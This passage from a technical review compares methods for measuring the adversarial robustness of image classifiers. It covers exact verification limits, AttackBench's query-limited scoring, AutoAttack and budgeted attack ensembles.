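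An exact solver can run out of time checking even a single radius, including on networks trained to be easy to certify. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 checks on six CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. About 5% of the checks timed out, but the share was 14.33% for one CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255. The solver proved that network robust on 60.28% of images, so its true accuracy under attack could be between 60.28% and 74.61%.

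Other networks are even harder to verify. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that solvers cannot certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, even with graphics cards and better bounds. Certified training makes the proofs easier but considerably reduces ordinary accuracy. Transformers are also difficult because their attention layers are not piecewise linear, so the ReLU encoding does not cover them. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, and their tasks used a perturbation budget of 1/255.

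For these reasons, nobody has exact minimum perturbations for large image classifiers. Rounding would limit their precision anyway, because a minimum perturbation lies on the decision boundary, where two programs running the same network can give different answers about which class has the higher logit. Ladner and colleagues had to use one fixed software version to check reported violations, and they put violations that held only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category.

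## Comparing attacks at equal numbers of queries

The inventors of most of the attacks described so far ran the comparisons themselves. Cinà and colleagues list several reasons not to trust such comparisons. The papers test attacks on different networks and on subsets of images that are hard to recreate. They use library versions of older attacks, which may not match the original code, and give the attacks very different amounts of computation, as in the earlier comparison with SuperDeepFool.

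Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench, a benchmark that runs every attack on the same networks and images with the same query limit. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, using the full test set, and on ImageNet networks, using 5,000 images.

### How AttackBench counts queries

AttackBench wraps the network in code that counts every forward and backward pass an attack makes. Once the attack has used its 2,000 queries on an image, the wrapper returns a correct classification and a gradient of zero. The attack can keep running, but it gets no new information about the network. The wrapper also records the smallest perturbation that worked, because some attacks return their last perturbation instead of their best.

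To get a perturbation size from a fixed-budget attack, AttackBench runs the attack at ten values of ε, with about 200 queries each. Under ℓ∞, it starts at 1/255 and doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success. Once the attack has failed at one value and succeeded at another, AttackBench uses binary search between them.

Forward and backward passes count equally, although they may not take the same time. This seems to matter little in practice. On one CIFAR-10 network, FAB made 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes, while DDN made 1,000 of each, and their running times differed by about 4%.

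Cinà and colleagues use each attack's code and default settings unchanged. This keeps them from tuning some attacks more carefully than others, but it favours attacks whose defaults suit 2,000 queries and puts Carlini and Wagner's attack, which was designed for far longer runs, at a disadvantage.

### The optimality score

For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found. These distances give the best robustness–perturbation curve that all the attacks achieve together. An attack's optimality score measures how close its own curve comes to that one:

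score = (ρ₀ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ₀ε₀ − area under the best curve)

Here ρ₀ is the network's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the largest perturbation size considered. The product ρ₀ε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds, so such an attack scores 0. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 1, or 100%.

Suppose two attacks find these distances for three correctly classified inputs:

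| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Here ε₀ is 0.8, the distance at which the best curve reaches zero. Each input counts as correctly classified up to its distance, so the area under a curve is the average distance, with distances above 0.8 counted as 0.8. The areas are 0.5 for A, 0.533 for B and 0.467 for the best curve. Attack A therefore scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.467) = 90%, and B scores 80%.

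Attack A's perturbations are 0%, 25% and 12.5% too large, so its score of 90% doesn't mean that they are 10% too large. The third input doesn't affect the score because its best distance equals ε₀, so A would still score 90% if it had failed on that input completely. In general, the score gives most weight to inputs close to the decision boundary.

The score also depends on which other attacks are in the comparison. If a third attack found a perturbation of 0.1 for the first input, A's score would drop to 82% and B's to 73%, even though neither attack had changed.

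### Which attacks came out ahead

The table averages the scores for the five CIFAR-10 networks, using the best library version of each attack.

| Norm | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₀ | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | VFGA, 80.2% |
| ℓ₁ | PDPGD, 93.4% | APGD, 91.2% | FMN, 90.4% |
| ℓ₂ | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | Targeted APGD, 92.2% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | BIM, 94.7% |

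σ-zero and VFGA are gradient attacks designed to change as few values as possible. PDPGD is a primal-dual method, which adjusts the perturbation and the weight of its misclassification penalty together. BIM is PGD started from the original image. APGD did well under three norms even though AttackBench split its queries between ten values of ε.

Averages hide some severe failures. Under ℓ₂, FAB scored between 86% and 97% on four of the networks but only 1.2% on the fifth. It found adversarial perturbations for 98% of the fifth network's images, but they were far too large, which a success rate with no limit on size would not have shown.

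On another of the networks, a few dozen queries were enough for most of the score:

| Attack, ℓ₂ | Queries per image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 28 | 67.2% |
| Trust region, first setting | 81 | 87.6% |
| Trust region, second setting | 406 | 89.1% |
| Targeted APGD | 1,115 | 98.9% |
| ALMA | 1,998 | 98.9% |
| DDN | 2,000 | 98.0% |

Cinà and colleagues classify the trust-region attack, introduced by Yao and colleagues, as ordinary gradient descent, so its score is not evidence about second derivatives. Of the attacks they scored, they list a quasi-Newton solver only for Brendel-Bethge. On this network, that attack used over 600 forward passes per image and computed no gradients, most likely because it never found the misclassified image it needs to start from. Its score of 26.5% therefore isn't evidence about quasi-Newton methods either.

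### Differences between programs

The choice of library could matter as much as the choice of attack. On the same network, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ₂ attack scored 96.0% in one library and 65.3% in another, where the default settings stopped it after 402 queries. Two versions of the trust-region attack had identical scores, but the original code needed 872 queries and the rewritten version 406.

Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors in the attacks' code but name only three, all of which caused crashes. Their tables show how an error could make a network look robust. One library's version of APGD worked properly on single images, but stopped after one forward pass when it attacked images in batches. Its 5.2% success rate on batches seems to consist of images that the network already misclassified.

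Running times varied more than query counts. On one network, the original APGD code took almost nine times as long as another library's version under ℓ₂, even though it made a third fewer queries. When run on one image at a time, the five leading ℓ∞ attacks took between 8.8 and 12.4 seconds. The difference in running time therefore probably comes from how the programs handle batches in which each image needs its own ε.

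### AutoAttack and its cost

AutoAttack, the usual ensemble of attacks, applies four in sequence at a fixed ε: APGD with the cross-entropy loss, APGD with a scaled margin loss, FAB, and the gradient-free Square Attack. The number of queries it uses depends on the network, because it skips the remaining attacks on an image once one succeeds. The averages that Scionis and colleagues report imply about 200 queries for an image on which an attack succeeds early and about 9,800 for one on which all four fail.

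A single attack can sometimes do nearly as well as an ensemble such as AutoAttack. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAttack and their own first-order attack, *SDM*, against an ImageNet transformer. AutoAttack reached an error rate of 70.52% in 112 hours on one graphics card, and SDM reached 70.31% in about three hours.

SDM first lowers the probability of the correct class, then switches to losses that make the most likely wrong class more probable than the correct one. Liu and colleagues compared it with other first-order attacks at 500 steps each. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, APGD caused errors on 49.4% of images and SDM on 54.4%. An attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss, published in 2016, reached 53.7%, which is most of SDM's gain over APGD. Liu and colleagues also chose SDM's settings on some of the networks used in the comparison, which gives it a slight advantage.

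### Dividing a budget among attacks

AutoAttack runs a fixed sequence of attacks, so users can't shorten it to save computing time or extend it to improve the result. Scionis and colleagues instead build ensembles for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They use only minimum-norm attacks, so each ensemble produces a whole robustness–perturbation curve.

The pool contains seven attacks. Each can also target the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, and most can restart from five random points. Each run is limited to 1,000 queries, so the ℓ₂ runs would take roughly 95,000 queries per image if they all used their full allowance. The best result from the whole pool is the reference, scored as 100%.

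A greedy algorithm decides how to spend a smaller budget:

1. Start with no queries assigned.
2. For every run, consider raising its allowance to each higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
3. Divide the resulting gain in average score by the number of added queries.
4. Make the change with the highest gain per query, and repeat until the budget runs out or nothing improves the score.

If 400 queries for one attack would add 2 points and 1,000 for another would add 3, the algorithm chooses the first. It can assign queries to a restart only if the attack's ordinary run has some, and it can't assign more to a less likely target class than to a more likely one. Since the algorithm never removes queries it has assigned, each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, and a user can continue an evaluation without starting again.

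This is how it divided the budget under ℓ₂:

| Attack, including restarts and targeted runs | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDGD | 1,400 | 4,300 | 6,100 |
| ALMA | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| APGDmin, scaled margin | 1,100 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| APGDmin, cross-entropy | 500 | 900 | 1,100 |

PDGD is related to PDPGD. Targeted runs are allocated no queries when the budget is 4,000, but 4,700 when it is 12,000, which is more than restarts are allocated. DDN is allocated none at any budget, even though it had the highest average ℓ₂ score in AttackBench. Presumably the other attacks already find most of what it finds.

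APGDmin is a new attack that turns APGD into a minimum-norm attack, so a single run can replace repeated runs at different values of ε. Like FMN, it shrinks its radius after a success and enlarges it after a failure, and its step size grows or shrinks with the radius. At checkpoints, it can halve its step size and restart from the best adversarial example. Under ℓ∞, the two versions of APGDmin receive most of the budget at every level.

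### Results against AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others (eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet), with 1,000 images each. The two groups' average scores differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the allocations were not overfitted to the first group. The next table gives scores for the 13 test networks, and for one of them separately.

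| Norm and networks | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries | As good as AutoAttack or better at 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁, mean | 97.83% | 97.83% | 98.61% | 98.94% | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ₂, mean | 97.14% | 98.83% | 99.36% | 99.56% | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ∞, mean | 99.23% | 99.29% | 99.47% | 99.57% | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ₂, network I3 | 93.67% | 96.74% | 97.91% | 98.42% | – |

AutoAttack has its lowest ℓ₂ score on I3, an ImageNet network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The second 4,000 queries added 1.17 points to the ensemble's score on I3, and the third added only 0.51. The average gains also shrink as queries increase. Under ℓ₂, the ensemble with the fewest queries reaches 98.83% with about 4% of the queries that the whole pool would use, and tripling that number closes less than two-thirds of the remaining gap.

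The comparison with AutoAttack isn't entirely even. AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at about ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below those lines, AutoAttack's score is too low, which could matter when the difference is a few tenths of a point. The reference also favours the ensembles because it consists of the best results from their own pool of attacks, which leaves out FAB and Square Attack. On the other hand, running AutoAttack at ten values of ε probably takes tens of thousands of queries per image, far more than any of the ensembles use.

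At the single ε for which people normally use AutoAttack, the advantage is smaller:

| Norm | As good as AutoAttack or better at 12,000 queries | Mean reduction in measured accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ₂ | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

AutoAttack left an ℓ₂ accuracy of 20.3% on I3, while the largest ensemble left 15.5%. But under ℓ∞, AutoAttack found slightly more errors on average and never used more than 6,691 queries per image on these networks, so it is still the better choice for a single ℓ∞ budget.

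### A high score is not a small distance to the minimum

The reference curve is only the best result of the pool. Every solver in the pool of Scionis and colleagues is a first-order attack, so any smaller perturbation that all of them fail to find is missing from the reference too. Suppose the true minimum perturbations in the three-input example were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, half as large as the best ones found. The published scores would still be 90% and 80%, but measured against the true minima, with ε₀ at 0.4, attack A would score 40% and attack B would score zero.

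Real errors are unlikely to be that large, judging by the exact distances for small networks. Large networks have no such check, but *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) shows that a strong first-order attack can miss many adversarial examples. The paper tests APGD on an ImageNet transformer with a fixed ℓ₁ budget, first as usual and then with no colour value allowed to change by more than 32/255. This limit only rules out some perturbations, so it can't create new adversarial examples, yet APGD's success rate rose from 63.5% to 78.75%. The ordinary attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 15% of the images.

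More restarts recovered only part of the loss. On another ImageNet network, five ordinary runs succeeded on 92.4% of images, while one run with changes limited to 64/255 succeeded on 92.7% with a fifth of the computation. Shirian and colleagues used 100 steps per run. A pool with several ℓ₁ attacks would find some of the missing errors, but it is unknown how many would remain.

The same limit applies to a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues suggest for comparing defences. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established network's curve after 12,000, they would reject the new network, since more queries can only lower its curve. This shows that the new network's curve would also be lower if both networks were attacked with 12,000 queries, but not that the new network is less robust, because a better attack might lower the established network's curve further.

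### Charging other kinds of search fairly

Adding more computationally intensive searches to the pool would test the reference directly. Scionis and colleagues note that their method needs only a distance for each image, so it could include another kind of attack once there is a suitable unit for measuring that attack's computation.

A second-order attack that estimates Hessian-vector products from differences between gradients can still be compared by number of queries, because each product takes two. At that rate, AttackBench's query limit would allow SOAE, the Newton-style attack of Qian and colleagues, 8 to 15 iterations on a CIFAR-10 image and at most one on an ImageNet image.

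Queries are harder to count for an attack that differentiates through the gradient calculation, because a counter of ordinary passes may miss the extra work. An evaluator could time it instead. If a gradient takes 10 milliseconds and a Hessian-vector product takes 25, the product should count as five queries. The attack also needs memory to store the intermediate results of the gradient calculation. If that halves the number of images that fit on a graphics card, the attack may take much longer on a full test set than one would expect from its time on one image. Timing every attack on the same card, each with the largest batch that fits, would account for this.

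Running time on stated hardware is the only sensible measure for exact solvers. A fair test would give the gradient attacks as much time as the solver and plot the smallest perturbation found so far against time for both. In AttackBench's runs on single images, APGD made about 160 queries per second. At that rate, it would make around 570,000 queries in an hour, nearly 50 times the largest ensemble budget. The test should also match the hardware on price, because solvers often run on ordinary processors and attacks on graphics cards.

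The evaluator should also record when the solver found its final perturbation and when it finished proving that no smaller one exists. Only the time taken to find the perturbation is comparable with an attack's running time. The total should also include one-off work, such as tuning an attack or building an ensemble, divided by the number of images that benefit from it. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their query budgets leave out the queries used to run the whole pool on the 17 networks from which they chose the ensembles.
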